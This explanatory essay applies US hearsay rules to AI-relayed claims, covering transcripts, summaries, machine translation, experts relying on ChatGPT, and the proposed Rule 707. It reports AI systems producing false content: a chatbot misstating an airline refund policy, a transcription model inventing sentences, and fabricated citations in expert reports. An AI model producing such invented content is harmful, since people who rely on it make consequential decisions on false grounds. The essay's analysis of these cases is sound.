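# What hearsay rules suggest about trusting AI-relayed claims in consequential decisions

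## What the hearsay rule excludes and why

Hearsay is a statement made outside the hearing that a party offers to prove that its content is true. In the simplest case, a witness tells the court what another person said, and that person never appears. Courts in the common-law tradition, which began in England and spread to the United States and other countries, generally refuse to consider hearsay but allow many exceptions. In US federal courts, the rule and its exceptions form Article VIII of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975.

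People outside courtrooms face the same difficulty whenever they must act on the word of someone they cannot question. AI systems add to it. A benefits officer may read an AI's summary of an interview that a colleague conducted, and a software agent may place an order because another agent reported a price. A relayed claim is a factual claim that reaches the decision-maker through an AI rather than from whoever observed the fact. Nobody wrote hearsay law for relayed claims, and it does not bind most of the people who receive them. But judges and rule drafters have long argued about when an absent speaker's word should count, and much of their reasoning is worth trying in other settings.

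### The definition

Rule 801, in the University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*, defines hearsay as a statement that the declarant (the person who made it) does not make while testifying at the current trial or hearing, and that a party offers to prove "the truth of the matter asserted". A statement is an oral or written assertion, or nonverbal conduct that a person intends as an assertion.

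Conduct counts as a statement under the hearsay rule only if the person means to assert something by it. A witness who points at a man in a lineup asserts something as plainly as if she had spoken. A pedestrian who opens an umbrella does not mean to tell anyone that it is raining, although an onlooker could infer it. The Advisory Committee that drafted the rules conceded that nobody has tested the actor's perception or memory in such cases, but it thought the dangers minimal when the actor did not mean to assert anything. Its notes accompany the rules in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013). A party who claims that the actor intended an assertion must show it, and doubtful cases are resolved in favor of admission.

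Under the current text of Rule 801, only a person can be a declarant, so an AI system cannot be one. In 2015 a federal appeals court considered a Google Earth map that prosecutors had used to show that an arrest took place north of the Mexican border. An officer had typed in coordinates, and the program had placed a labeled tack on the map. The court acknowledged that a tack placed by hand would have been "classic hearsay". Because software had placed this one, the court held that it was not hearsay and left doubts about its accuracy to other rules, chiefly authentication, which requires a party to show that an item is what the party claims it is. *Machine Testimony*, Andrea Roth's 2017 article in the Yale Law Journal, opens with this case as an example of how uncertainly courts handle information from machines.

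A witness's own earlier statements can also be hearsay, because they were made outside the current hearing. Rule 801 exempts some of them, along with a party's statements that the opponent offers against that party. The older text exempted a witness's earlier inconsistent statement only if the witness had made it under penalty of perjury, in a formal proceeding or a deposition. In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) ordered an amendment, effective December 1, 2026, that drops this condition. The declarant need only testify now and be subject to cross-examination about the earlier statement. The amendment leaves the basic definition of hearsay unchanged, but it treats later cross-examination as an adequate substitute for an oath at the time of speaking.

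Whether a statement is hearsay depends as much on what it is offered to prove as on where it came from. In a 1950 case, General Motors had ended a car dealer's franchise, and the dealer contended that the real reason was its refusal to finance sales through an affiliated finance company. General Motors offered letters of complaint from the dealer's customers to help explain its decision. The letters were not hearsay when used this way, because the company had received them and they helped explain its decision even if every customer was mistaken. If General Motors had offered the same letters to prove that the dealer had treated its customers badly, they would have been hearsay, because the jury would have had to believe customers whom nobody had questioned.

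### Four dangers and three safeguards

Suppose a neighbor tells a police officer that a blue van ran a red light, and the officer repeats this at trial. The neighbor may have misperceived the event because of dusk or distance. If she spoke to the officer a week later, she may have misremembered it. She may have lied, perhaps to protect the other driver. Or she may have worded it unclearly, using "ran" to mean that the van entered the junction on yellow.

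The Supreme Court listed the same four dangers in *Williamson v. United States*, a 1994 decision included in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Federal Rules of Evidence*. The rules' drafters preferred to count three (perception, memory and narration) and regarded sincerity as an aspect of the others. The number matters little, though keeping sincerity separate will help when the speaker is a machine.

Unclear wording is the easiest of the four to overlook. Roth imagines a robbery victim who tells an officer he is "damn sure" he has picked the right man, meaning about 80 percent certain. A jury that hears the phrase only from the officer may take it to mean 99 percent. In another of her examples, someone standing in front of an air-conditioning duct in a warm room says that it is cold. Neither speaker has lied, forgotten anything or misperceived anything, and a question or two would clear up what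 each meant.

The legal scholar Laurence Tribe arranged the dangers in a diagram known as the testimonial triangle. A listener infers from the speaker's words what the speaker believed, and from that belief what happened. The first inference can fail if the speaker was insincere or unclear, and the second if the speaker misperceived or misremembered the event. The complaint letters were harmless when General Motors offered them to explain its own decision, because the jury only had to accept that the letters had arrived and did not need to make either inference.

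When a witness testifies in person, three safeguards address these dangers. The witness takes an oath, the jury and the opposing party can observe the witness's demeanor, and the opposing lawyer can cross-examine. The drafters wrote in their notes (U.S. Government Publishing Office edition) that they suspected the oath had lost some of its force over time. They reported a traditional belief that demeanor provides valuable clues, and added that a witness may find it harder to lie in front of the person whom the lie would hurt. They gave the most weight to cross-examination, but they called confidence in its effectiveness a belief, "or perhaps hope". They also doubted that everyone would accept the treatise writer John Henry Wigmore's praise of it as "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth".

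The oath and demeanor mainly concern sincerity. An honest witness who misread a license plate will swear to the wrong number in a steady voice. Cross-examination is the only one of the three that can address all four dangers, so most explanations of the hearsay rule focus on its absence.

### Reasons for exclusion

Lawyers usually give three reasons for keeping hearsay out. The speaker has not been questioned, so a mistake or a lie may pass unnoticed. Factfinders, the jurors or judge who decide the facts, may overvalue the report because they cannot tell what questioning would have revealed. And exclusion pushes parties to bring the better source, usually the person who observed the event.

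*Best evidence rule*, a chapter on an old doctrine that required the best evidence the case allowed, describes the doctrine as a traditional justification for rejecting hearsay, but notes that it fell out of use long ago. Nance (1988), in *Best Evidence Principle*, argued that a broader principle survives, under which a party should present the best evidence reasonably available. He criticized judges who assumed that evidence law contains no such principle.

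These reasons do not always lead to the same result. If the only person who saw an event has died, her account is still untested, but excluding it cannot produce a better source and only loses the one available. People also disagree about what the rule is for. Sevier's *Testing Tribe's Triangle* says that policymakers have vacillated between treating it as a means to accurate decisions and treating it as a matter of procedural justice, meaning fairness in how decisions are made. A person who loses a job or a benefit because of an accuser who never appeared may have a complaint even if the accusation was true. In US criminal trials, the Sixth Amendment separately gives defendants a right to confront the witnesses against them. That right overlaps with the hearsay rule, but the rule's drafters deliberately kept the two separate.

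### How the exceptions work

The drafters did not want to exclude all hearsay, and they knew of no one who did. They explain in their notes, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office edition, that much evidence without the three safeguards may be better than much evidence with them, and that a court would be foolish always to choose no evidence over imperfect evidence. They considered abolishing the rule but were unwilling to admit an unavailable speaker's words without some particular assurance of credibility. They also considered letting judges weigh each statement individually, but thought this would give judges too much discretion and make it hard for lawyers to predict rulings and prepare for trial. They kept the common-law method, a general exclusion with exceptions for classes of statement.

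A hearsay exception is a class of hearsay that courts admit because rule makers think the circumstances of the statement, or the need for it, make up for the missing cross-examination. Rule 803 contains exceptions based on circumstances, which apply whether or not the declarant could testify. One covers excited utterances, which are statements about a startling event by someone still under the stress of it. The theory is that excitement briefly stops reflection, and with it the ability to invent a story. Critics objected as early as 1928 that excitement also makes people worse observers. Both points can be right, because a circumstance that reduces insincerity may increase misperception, so whether conditions were "reliable" depends on which danger is in question.

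Rule 804 applies only when the declarant is unavailable, so its exceptions rest on need as well as reliability. The drafters preferred testimony in person to hearsay, and hearsay of a specified quality to losing the evidence altogether. One exception covers statements by people who believe they are about to die, and the drafters cited the powerful psychological pressure on such a speaker. The House Judiciary Committee, which reviewed the draft, did not consider these statements among the most reliable kinds of hearsay. It still allowed them in homicide prosecutions, where it saw an exceptional need for the evidence, and in civil cases, where nobody risks prison.

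A circumstance that favors trusting a speaker supports only the assertions it bears on. In *Williamson*, police found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car driven by Reginald Harris, who told a federal agent that he was carrying it for Williamson. Harris refused to testify at Williamson's trial, and the judge let the agent repeat what Harris had said. The prosecution relied on the exception for statements against interest, which assumes that people say damaging things about themselves only if they believe them. According to the opinion in the Lewis & Clark Law School reading, the Supreme Court held that the exception covers only remarks that individually incriminate the speaker. Harris's admission that he knew about the cocaine damaged him, but his claim that Williamson was behind it may have helped him, since minor participants often receive shorter sentences. The Court observed that mixing truth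 with falsehood is an effective way to lie, and it sent the case back for the lower court to examine the remarks one by one.

Both rules still require firsthand knowledge, except on a few matters such as family history. The drafters regarded the absent declarant as a witness, and a witness must have perceived what she describes. An exception can excuse her absence from court, but it does not allow her to rely on rumor.

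Congress also kept a residual exception for trustworthy statements that fit none of the listed classes. The Senate Judiciary Committee had in mind a case about a courthouse tower that collapsed. The insurance covered lightning but not structural decay, and investigators had found charred timbers in the ruins. The insurer offered an unsigned newspaper article, more than 50 years old, about a fire in the courthouse during its construction, to show that something other than lightning might have charred the timbers. No existing exception covered the article, but the court admitted it because it could not imagine a small-town reporter describing a courthouse fire that had never happened.

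The following table sets several exceptions against the dangers that they supposedly reduce.

| Exception | Federal rule | Danger it supposedly reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Business records | 803(6) | Misperception, faulty memory and, to a lesser degree, insincerity |
| Present sense impression | 803(1) | Insincerity and faulty memory |
| Former testimony (declarant unavailable) | 804(b)(1) | All four, through the earlier oath and chance to examine the witness |
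| Statement in the belief of imminent death (declarant unavailable) | 804(b)(2) | Insincerity |
| Statement against interest (declarant unavailable) | 804(b)(3) | Insincerity |
| Residual exception | 807 | No fixed danger; the judge looks for guarantees of trustworthiness in the particular case |

The listed classes most often address insincerity. Only former testimony does much about unclear wording, because a lawyer has already had the chance to ask what the witness meant. There is no strong evidence that the classes work as intended. Roth describes the exceptions as largely traditional and empirically unfounded, and the drafters acknowledged the criticism that the scheme does not realistically separate good hearsay from bad. It seems safest to treat each exception as a hypothesis about what makes a report reliable.

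### Statements from a language model

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers first train it on a huge quantity of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. When a user asks a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, the software selects one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Further training, some of it based on people's ratings of answers, changes these probabilities. The content of an answer may come from patterns learned in training, from documents or search results in the model's input, or from both, and a reader often cannot tell which from the text alone. Producing the next token does not in itself involve checking whether the answer is true, although developers can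 connect a model to search engines and other tools that make checking possible.

A law school blog at Pace University gives the example of a chatbot that tells a user the deadline for filing an injury claim. The message's accuracy does not matter if the user offers it to explain why she filed late, but it does if a party offers it to prove what the deadline was. In that case, the chatbot has no human perception or memory for a lawyer to probe. The usual hearsay exceptions give little help because most of them assume a human speaker, such as those for statements made while startled or in the belief that one is dying.

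Roth proposed a set of counterparts for machines in general. She replaced insincerity with falsehood by design, as when Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to report misleading emissions during pollution tests, and she replaced misperception with analytical error. Machines can also be inarticulate, but she thought they do not suffer memory loss. She was writing before the current language models, and a model that reproduces a fact from its training text with the wrong date has something like a faulty memory.

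The circumstances that reduce these dangers may also be different for an AI than for a person. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) suggests that a party offering machine-learning output that nobody can explain may compensate by showing how the system was trained and that its process has a low error rate, for example through validation studies. Such evidence describes a system's performance over many cases, unlike evidence of excitement or self-interest, which is about one speaker on one occasion. Anyone deciding whether to rely on an AI's statement therefore needs to know which of the four dangers have counterparts in the model and what would reduce them.

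## Identifying whose statement an AI output is

The four dangers concern whoever made the claim, so the first step with any AI output is to identify who that was. The output may pass on a person's statement, or it may be the AI's own statement, with content the system inferred rather than merely repeated. Very often it is a mixture, and different parts need different questions.

### One interview, three outputs

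Suppose that, a week after the event, an investigator interviews the neighbor who saw the blue van and runs the recording through an AI system. The transcript reads, "I think the van went through on red. I looked up when I heard the horn." The summary reads, "The witness saw the van run a red light." Below the summary, the system has added, "The van driver was probably at fault."

The transcript passes on the neighbor's statement. An AI output does this when a particular person made the same assertion, with the same meaning, so that the output would have been different if she had spoken differently. The software may have mistranscribed a word, which anyone with the recording can check, but it has added no claim of its own about the junction, so the neighbor is the person to question.

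The conclusion about fault is the AI's own statement. The test is whether anyone could confirm or deny the claim from their own knowledge, without relying on the output. The neighbor never talked about fault, and the investigator was not there. Questioning the neighbor would show whether the system started from good information, but not whether her account supports the conclusion that the driver was at fault.

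The summary mixes the neighbor's assertions with the AI's. A reader can test for this by splitting the output into single assertions and checking whether a person made each one. The neighbor said she thought the van went through on red, but not that she saw it enter the junction. She looked up only when she heard the horn, and the light may have changed by then. The summary also omits her "I think". A reader who takes the sentence as hers will credit her with a better view and more confidence than she claimed. In *Williamson*, the Supreme Court required the same remark-by-remark treatment of Harris's confession.

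The type of software alone does not determine whose statement an output is. A transcription program that tidies up hesitant speech can produce a mixture of the speaker's words and the program's, and a chatbot's long answer may contain one sentence copied exactly from a police report.

### Why machines make no "statements" in US courts

American courts developed their position on machine output in cases about laboratory instruments and computer records, well before chatbots. Judge Niemeyer explained the reasoning at length in *United States v. Washington* (2007), writing for the federal appeals court of the Fourth Circuit. Police had stopped Dwonne Washington for driving about 30 miles an hour in a 55 zone. Three technicians at a military laboratory ran his blood through a gas chromatograph, an instrument that separates and measures the chemicals in a sample, and it printed some 20 pages of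 data. The laboratory's director, Barry Levine, who had never seen the sample, read the printouts and testified that the blood contained alcohol and the drug PCP. Washington argued that the data were the technicians' hearsay and that he had a right to confront them.

The majority disagreed. No technician had looked at the blood and concluded that it contained PCP, and under questioning the technicians could only have pointed to the printout, which Levine also had. The claim therefore came from the instrument, and it was not hearsay because only a person can make a statement under Rule 801. The court treated accuracy as a matter of authentication. The party offering the data must lay a foundation by first showing that the machine is reliable, that somebody calibrated it correctly and that the right blood went in. Washington had not challenged any of these points.

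Judge Michael dissented, arguing that the results were the technicians' statements because the technicians had helped produce them. In his view, a computer's assertion escapes the hearsay rule only if no person assisted or supplied input. The majority replied in a footnote that he failed to distinguish a chromatograph from a typewriter or telephone. Unlike a telephone, which carries what its user says, a chromatograph transmits data it derives from the sample, regardless of what the operator would have said about it.

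For AI, the footnote is more useful than the dissent's test. Nearly every chatbot answer follows a human prompt, so the dissent's test would make almost all of them the user's statements, even when the user asked because she did not know the answer. The footnote focuses on where the content came from. A chatbot that corrects the spelling in an email works like the typewriter, and one that estimates a car's speed from photographs of skid marks is closer to the chromatograph. But that comparison settles only whose claim it is, not whether it is reliable. The legal treatise the majority relied on was discussing "well-accepted scientific or mathematical techniques", and a language model's opinion about who caused a crash would be hard to count as one.

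*United States v. Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015) applied the same reasoning to a Google Earth satellite image marked with a tack. Nobody at trial had explained how the tack got there, so the record did not show whether a person or the program had placed it. The appeal judges typed the coordinates into Google Earth themselves and got an identical tack, which showed that the program had placed it. Judge Kozinski explained that placing and labeling a tack by hand is like drawing an X on a paper map and writing "hidden treasure" beside it. A person can put that mark in the wrong place, but someone who types in coordinates has no role in working out where the tack will go.

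This kind of reconstruction depends on the program giving the same result every time. *Who Is the Expert When Expert Witnesses Use AI* (Drug and Device Law Blog, 2026) describes *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York case in which a witness had used the chatbot Copilot to calculate damages. The court tried Copilot on what should have been a simple calculation and got three different answers, none of which matched the witness's figure. The witness could not recall his prompt. If nobody has kept the prompt and the output, it may be impossible to tell afterwards what the person contributed and what the machine did.

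Other courts have taken the same approach to fax headers, laboratory results and, in Arizona in 2020, an automatic email with a security video attached. Horrigan, in *High-Tech Hearsay*, collects these cases and quotes the law professor Brian Sites, who found courts mostly unconcerned about the growing number of "witnesses" whom nobody can cross-examine. Cole (2026), in *AI-generated evidence in California courts*, points out that the less a human contributes to an output, the more easily it avoids the hearsay rule. A claims adjuster's memo about an accident needs a hearsay exception, but an AI's memo about the same accident may not, even though only the adjuster could be called to testify. Proposals to change the law are largely a response to this problem.

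In older cases, there was usually a person to question because someone had interpreted the machine's output. In *United States v. Moon* (2008, reproduced on FindLaw), the Seventh Circuit compared instrument readings with a patient's blood test. The court reasoned that the laboratory's raw results are not statements in any useful sense, but a physician who infers from them that the patient has diabetes is making a statement. When an AI system produces the diagnosis directly from the blood sample, there may be no physician to question.

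### Passing hearsay through a chatbot

In July 2025 a federal court in Tennessee extended earlier rulings on machine output to a report made partly with AI. Malia LLC was suing State Farm for refusing an insurance claim, and State Farm offered as evidence a wind verification report from a system that combined storm models, AI, radar data and "real-world observations". Malia objected that the report was hearsay. According to Internet Cases' *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?*, the court rejected the objection because the report contained raw data from a machine or algorithm, and it cited an earlier ruling about logs of fax transmissions.

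A fax log records what a machine did, whereas the wind report reconstructs a storm by inferring the weather at a particular place. So far as the report rests on radar and models, it is still the AI's own statement, and the court's result follows from the definition in Rule 801. But if any of the observations were people's accounts of what the wind did, that part of the report relayed human statements and was not "raw data".

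Internet Cases also asks whether a party could use a chatbot to escape the hearsay rule. Suppose the neighbor refuses to testify, so a lawyer types her account into a chatbot, asks for a neutral incident report and offers the result as machine output. Under a literal reading of the cases holding that machine-generated data cannot be hearsay, the report would be admitted. Internet Cases expects courts to look at where the content came from and treat the report as a reorganized version of the person's assertions. Courts should do so, because if the claim about the red light would disappear without the neighbor's account in the input, it is her claim, however the chatbot has worded it.

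The right approach is less clear when the lawyer gives a chatbot five people's accounts and asks who was at fault. The answer may depend on all five accounts without repeating any of them. Courts already have this problem with human experts. Rule 703 lets an expert rely on inadmissible material if others in the field would reasonably do so, but it limits when the party that called the expert can show that material to the jury. The opposing lawyer can then ask the expert how much each account mattered. A chatbot will answer that question too, but its answer may not describe how it reached its conclusion. It is safer to treat the judgment as the AI's own and to ask separately whether each account is credible.

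### Interpreters and machine translation

Courts sometimes treat an intermediary as if she were not there. A conduit is an intermediary, such as an interpreter, whose words count as those of the original speaker. In *United States v. Nazemian* (1991), a federal agent testified about conversations with the defendant that had gone through an interpreter, and the interpreter did not testify. The Ninth Circuit held that judges should decide case by case whether the translated words are fairly the speaker's own. It listed four factors:

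- which party supplied the interpreter;
- whether the interpreter had a motive to mislead or distort;
- the interpreter's qualifications and language skill;
- whether later actions were consistent with the statements as translated.

If the interpreter counts as a conduit, the translation adds no new layer of hearsay.

The Eleventh Circuit took a contrary approach in *United States v. Charles* (2013). A border officer had questioned Manoucheka Charles, who spoke Haitian Creole, through a telephone interpreter. At her trial for using an altered travel document, the officer repeated the English words he had heard. The court held that the interpreter had made those English statements, so the Sixth Amendment entitled Charles to cross-examine the interpreter. Translators choose their words, and only this interpreter could explain those choices. Charles still lost her appeal because she had not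 objected at trial and the error was not plain under existing law. The ruling was about the right of confrontation and left in place earlier decisions that treated interpreters as the speaker's agents for hearsay purposes.

The *Nazemian* factors transfer fairly well to translation software. A program has no stake in a case, but the party that chose it or wrote its instructions may have one. Measured accuracy in the language and dialect involved can replace an interpreter's qualifications. As with a human interpreter, later conduct can support the translation, for example if it has a man agreeing to meet at noon and he then turns up at noon.

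*Charles* applies poorly to software interpreters. It protects defendants by treating the interpreter as a declarant, and software cannot be a declarant under Rule 801. An agency that replaced its telephone interpreters with software might therefore remove the witness whom *Charles* entitles a defendant to question.

One well-known ruling on machine translation, *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), concerned consent to a search, not hearsay. A Kansas state trooper used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver whether he could search the car. The program chose the verb *buscar*, so the question came out closer to "Can I look for the car?" A federal judge was not satisfied that the driver had understood and freely agreed, and suppressed the drugs found in the search. Translation software has improved a great deal since then, but the judge's method of comparing the original with the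 translation at the sentence on which the decision depended is still a good one.

### Transcripts and summaries

A transcript is about as close to a conduit as AI output gets, provided that someone keeps the recording. Engineers usually measure its accuracy by the word error rate. They add up the words that the software substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divide by the number of words actually spoken (N):

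word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The error rate varies a lot with the audio. In 2025 the chip maker NVIDIA published results for its speech model Canary-Qwen, which averaged 5.6 percent over eight English test sets. The rate was about 1.6 percent on clearly read audiobooks and about 10 percent on recorded meetings. An interview in a police station or a benefits office probably resembles the meetings more than the audiobooks. At 10 percent, the transcript of a 1,000-word interview would contain about 100 errors.

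Most of those errors would be harmless, but the error rate counts every word equally. If the neighbor said "I did not see the driver" and the software dropped "not", the mistake would reverse her meaning but add only 0.1 percentage points to the error rate for the 1,000-word interview.

Some transcription errors are inventions. In *Careless Whisper*, Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper transcription system on thousands of short recordings and found that about 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. In one transcript, Whisper added words about a knife and killing people to a remark about a boy and an umbrella. They ran the tests in 2023, so the rate is out of date. But an invented sentence looks exactly like a real one in a transcript, so a reader needs the recording to detect it.

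Even a good summary is not a conduit, because the system has selected what to leave out. Under *Nazemian*, it would be hard to defend treating an interpreter as a conduit if she had turned half an hour of conversation into three sentences, whatever her qualifications. A decision-maker can reasonably use a summary to find the passage that matters and then rely on the transcript, or on the recording if the exact words are in dispute.

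### A reason for every link

Hearsay often contains other hearsay. Rule 805 admits a combined statement only if each part fits an exception. The rule's drafters gave the example of a hospital record that states a patient's age as reported by his wife. The exception for business records covers the hospital's entry, but the wife was not acting as part of the hospital's routine, so her statement needs its own exception, possibly the one for statements made to obtain medical treatment.

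The neighbor's interview makes a longer chain, particularly if the investigator copies the AI's conclusion into a report.

| Link | Whose claim it is | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbor's account | The neighbor's | Her testimony, or an exception that fits |
| The recording | Nobody's; the device makes no assertion | Proof that it is the recording of this interview |
| The transcript | The neighbor's, if the software is accurate enough | A check against the recording |
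| The summary | Partly hers and partly the AI's | Support in the transcript for each assertion |
| The conclusion about fault | The AI's | A foundation for the system's reliability on such questions, and sound inputs |
| The investigator's report | The investigator's, repeating the AI's | An exception for the report, and everything above |

Strictly, Rule 805 applies only to the links that are hearsay. A lawyer would demand a hearsay exception for the neighbor's statement and another for the investigator's, but none for the AI steps between them, which the authentication rules cover. People outside court have little reason to keep that distinction. They can ask why they should trust each link, whether a person or a machine made it.

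In this example, the weakest link is probably the first, the neighbor's own statement. She spoke calmly, a week later, about something that did not affect her own interests, and none of the usual hearsay exceptions clearly applies, even if the transcript is perfect.

### When a company or person owns the words

Rule 801(d)(2) exempts a party's own statements from the hearsay rule when the opponent offers them. It also covers statements that the party adopted as true, statements by a person the party authorized to speak on the subject, and statements by the party's agent or employee about matters within the scope of the job. The drafters did not require any sign that such a statement is reliable, or even that the speaker had firsthand knowledge. They based the exemption on the adversary system, in which a party can hardly complain that it could not cross-examine itself.

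Adoption is the easiest of these routes to apply to AI. A manager who reads an AI's account of an accident and sends it to a customer as the company's explanation has made it the company's statement. The provision on authorized speakers refers to "a person", so it fits a chatbot badly. A court may not need that provision, because an answer that is the AI's own is not hearsay. The remaining dispute is usually over whether the company is responsible for what its system told people.

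A Canadian tribunal faced that dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt read in an answer from the chatbot on Air Canada's website that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days after the ticket was issued. Another page of the website ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought tickets and applied after his trip, and Air Canada refused. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, holding that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it, and that customers had no reason to trust one page over another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

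*Moffatt* was a small claim about negligent misrepresentation, and the tribunal made no ruling on hearsay. But its reasoning fits the logic of Rule 801(d)(2), in that a company that uses a system to answer the public's questions should not be able to disown the answers. This logic works only against the company, since it makes the company responsible for the answers without making them more likely to be true. Moffatt could hold Air Canada to the chatbot's answer, but Air Canada could not have offered another of the chatbot's answers as proof that it had treated him properly.

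### An expert who signs what ChatGPT wrote

A person can also take responsibility for AI content by testifying to it. This supplies the missing oath and cross-examination, but it helps only if the witness can answer for the content.

A Texas trial in the summer of 2026 raised this question publicly. An explosion at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston had killed three people in 2020. Victims sued 3M, alleging that it had not properly serviced the factory's gas detection system, and 3M hired an engineer named Autenrieth to write an independent report. Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026) recounts how the plaintiffs' lawyers found a five-page document that looked AI-generated. They paused his deposition, the questioning under oath before trial, for three hours while he gathered 350 pages of ChatGPT logs. In one prompt, quoted in Koebler's *Show How 3M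 Is 0% at Fault* (2026), he asked for a report that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault". In another exchange, he uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked what he was looking at. The plaintiffs claimed that ChatGPT had produced more than 80 percent of the report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*.

3M tried to disqualify its own expert, and the plaintiffs took the unusual step of calling him as a witness. On August 10 the jury awarded 24 plaintiffs $61.5 million and found 3M 30 percent responsible. 3M plans to appeal. Nobody can tell from the verdict how much the ChatGPT logs mattered, because juries in earlier trials over the same explosion had disagreed. Neural IT's *$61.5 Million Verdict in Watson Grinding Explosion Case Puts 3M in Spotlight* reports that some had returned verdicts against 3M totaling more than $156 million, while another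 had found it not liable.

Autenrieth's report mixed human and AI statements, but his signature presented all of it as an engineer's opinion. His prompt already contained the most important claim, that 3M bore no fault, so calling the report "AI-generated" would hide a human assertion. Some of the supporting argument was presumably the AI's own. Where he relied on ChatGPT to tell him what a picture showed, he was in much the same position as the technicians in *Washington*, who could only have pointed to the printout.

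Judges have excluded reports on this ground even when the expert admitted using AI. In the 2023 *Celsius* bankruptcy case, summarized by Drug and Device Law Blog, an expert submitted a 172-page report that AI had generated within 72 hours. He testified that people would have needed more than 1,000 hours to write a comprehensive report. He had not reviewed the sources it cited, and the court found the report unreliable. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), an expert on hammers finished his report before asking ChatGPT about the best way to attach a hammer head, and the answer matched his opinion. The court let him testify because his opinion rested on decades of experience and he said he had not relied on ChatGPT.

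Other courts have focused on false citations. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), an expert on the dangers of AI cited two academic articles that did not exist, and the judge excluded his whole declaration. Law360's *Bot Errors Doom Expert's Credibility In Tainted-Supplement Suit* reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in Washington State ended a lawsuit over an allegedly tainted supplement after a key expert's report turned out to contain invented citations.

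Drug and Device Law Blog argues that *Kohls* reached the right result for the wrong reason. Courts have long held that one expert may not simply "parrot" another, and the blog would apply the same rule to an expert who parrots an AI. This is the better ground for exclusion, because an expert can correct every false citation and still be unable to defend the conclusions.

Whether an expert is parroting an AI system depends on what she asked it to do, so lawyers have begun to demand the prompts. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a recent ruling about an expert whose team had used AI prompts to pick the documents she reviewed. The judge held that federal procedure required her to disclose the prompts because they were part of the basis for her opinions, but nobody had kept a complete record of them.

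## Choosing a rule for statements that are the AI's own

Judges can at least make an expert witness defend the AI she relied on. Under Rule 702, the party calling an expert must show that her testimony will help the factfinder, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. Since a 2023 amendment, the rule has explicitly required the judge to find each of these more likely than not. If the expert used AI to reach her opinion, the AI must meet the same test. No rule clearly sets a comparable test for an ordinary witness who reports what an AI concluded.

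### The gap for ordinary witnesses

Suppose a police officer investigating a pharmacy burglary types her notes into a chatbot, including two witnesses' descriptions of the burglar and a list of four local men with burglary convictions. She asks which of the four probably did it, and the chatbot names Hale. At Hale's trial, the prosecutor asks her how the investigation went, and she answers that a chatbot concluded Hale was the burglar.

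Several objections Hale's lawyer might raise don't quite apply. The officer has the personal knowledge a witness needs, because she saw the answer on her screen. The rule against ordinary witnesses giving opinions that require technical expertise doesn't stop her, because she is reporting the chatbot's opinion and not her own. The hearsay rule would stop her from repeating a colleague's view that Hale did it, but it doesn't cover the chatbot's answer because a chatbot is not a person. Authentication takes only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the output is what the prosecutor says it is. The judge could still exclude the answer under Rule 403 if the danger of misleading or prejudicing the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Many judges probably would, but nothing requires them to.

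The law professor Jeffrey Bellin uses almost the same example in the abstract of a forthcoming Harvard Law Review article, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, describes the same gap in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). He gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and has no idea how it works.

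The gap matters only for output that is the AI's own statement. At the committee's May 2026 meeting, Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, illustrated the distinction with Cellebrite, a product that police use to extract data from phones. A plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert. But if investigators then feed the copy into an AI tool that infers who is connected to whom, the tool is doing analysis that would otherwise take a human analyst. Roth told the same meeting that a judge today could admit that kind of conclusion through an ordinary witness without applying Rule 702.

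### Treating the AI as an expert

The committee proposed a new Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's four requirements to an AI's conclusion whenever a human witness would have to meet them to say the same thing. The argument for the rule is that a party should not be able to avoid the test for experts by submitting a machine's output instead of calling an expert. The committee decided against adding this to Rule 702, which it had just amended and which covers experts of every kind.

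The Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure published the first draft in August 2025 in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2025), with comments due by February 16, 2026. The draft covered "machine-generated evidence" but exempted "simple scientific instruments". The agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) mentions more than 70 written comments, while the minutes attached to Furman's report record 59 by the deadline. Of those 59, only three supported the draft as it stood, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

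Some opponents thought the rule would backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, argued that it would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Others feared that it would let parties offer AI evidence without an expert. In a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this". She is right about current law, but a rule that sets out how to offer AI evidence without an expert may still make lawyers more willing to try it.

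Another objection was to the link with Rule 702. In testimony collected for a January hearing, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) was urged to write separate standards for machines, so that readers would not have to adapt "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" to models and algorithms. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, replied that experts will often present AI output themselves. With separate standards, the same output would then have to pass two different tests.

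The hardest question was whether to require a human expert. Daily Journal's *You can't cross-examine a machine* argues that an expert can explain why she gave some data priority and how confident she is, and that AI evidence should rarely be admitted without a witness who can answer such questions. This is a good reason to want an expert, up to a point. An expert on a face-matching program can explain how its developers trained and tested it, but may know no better than the jury why it matched a particular face.

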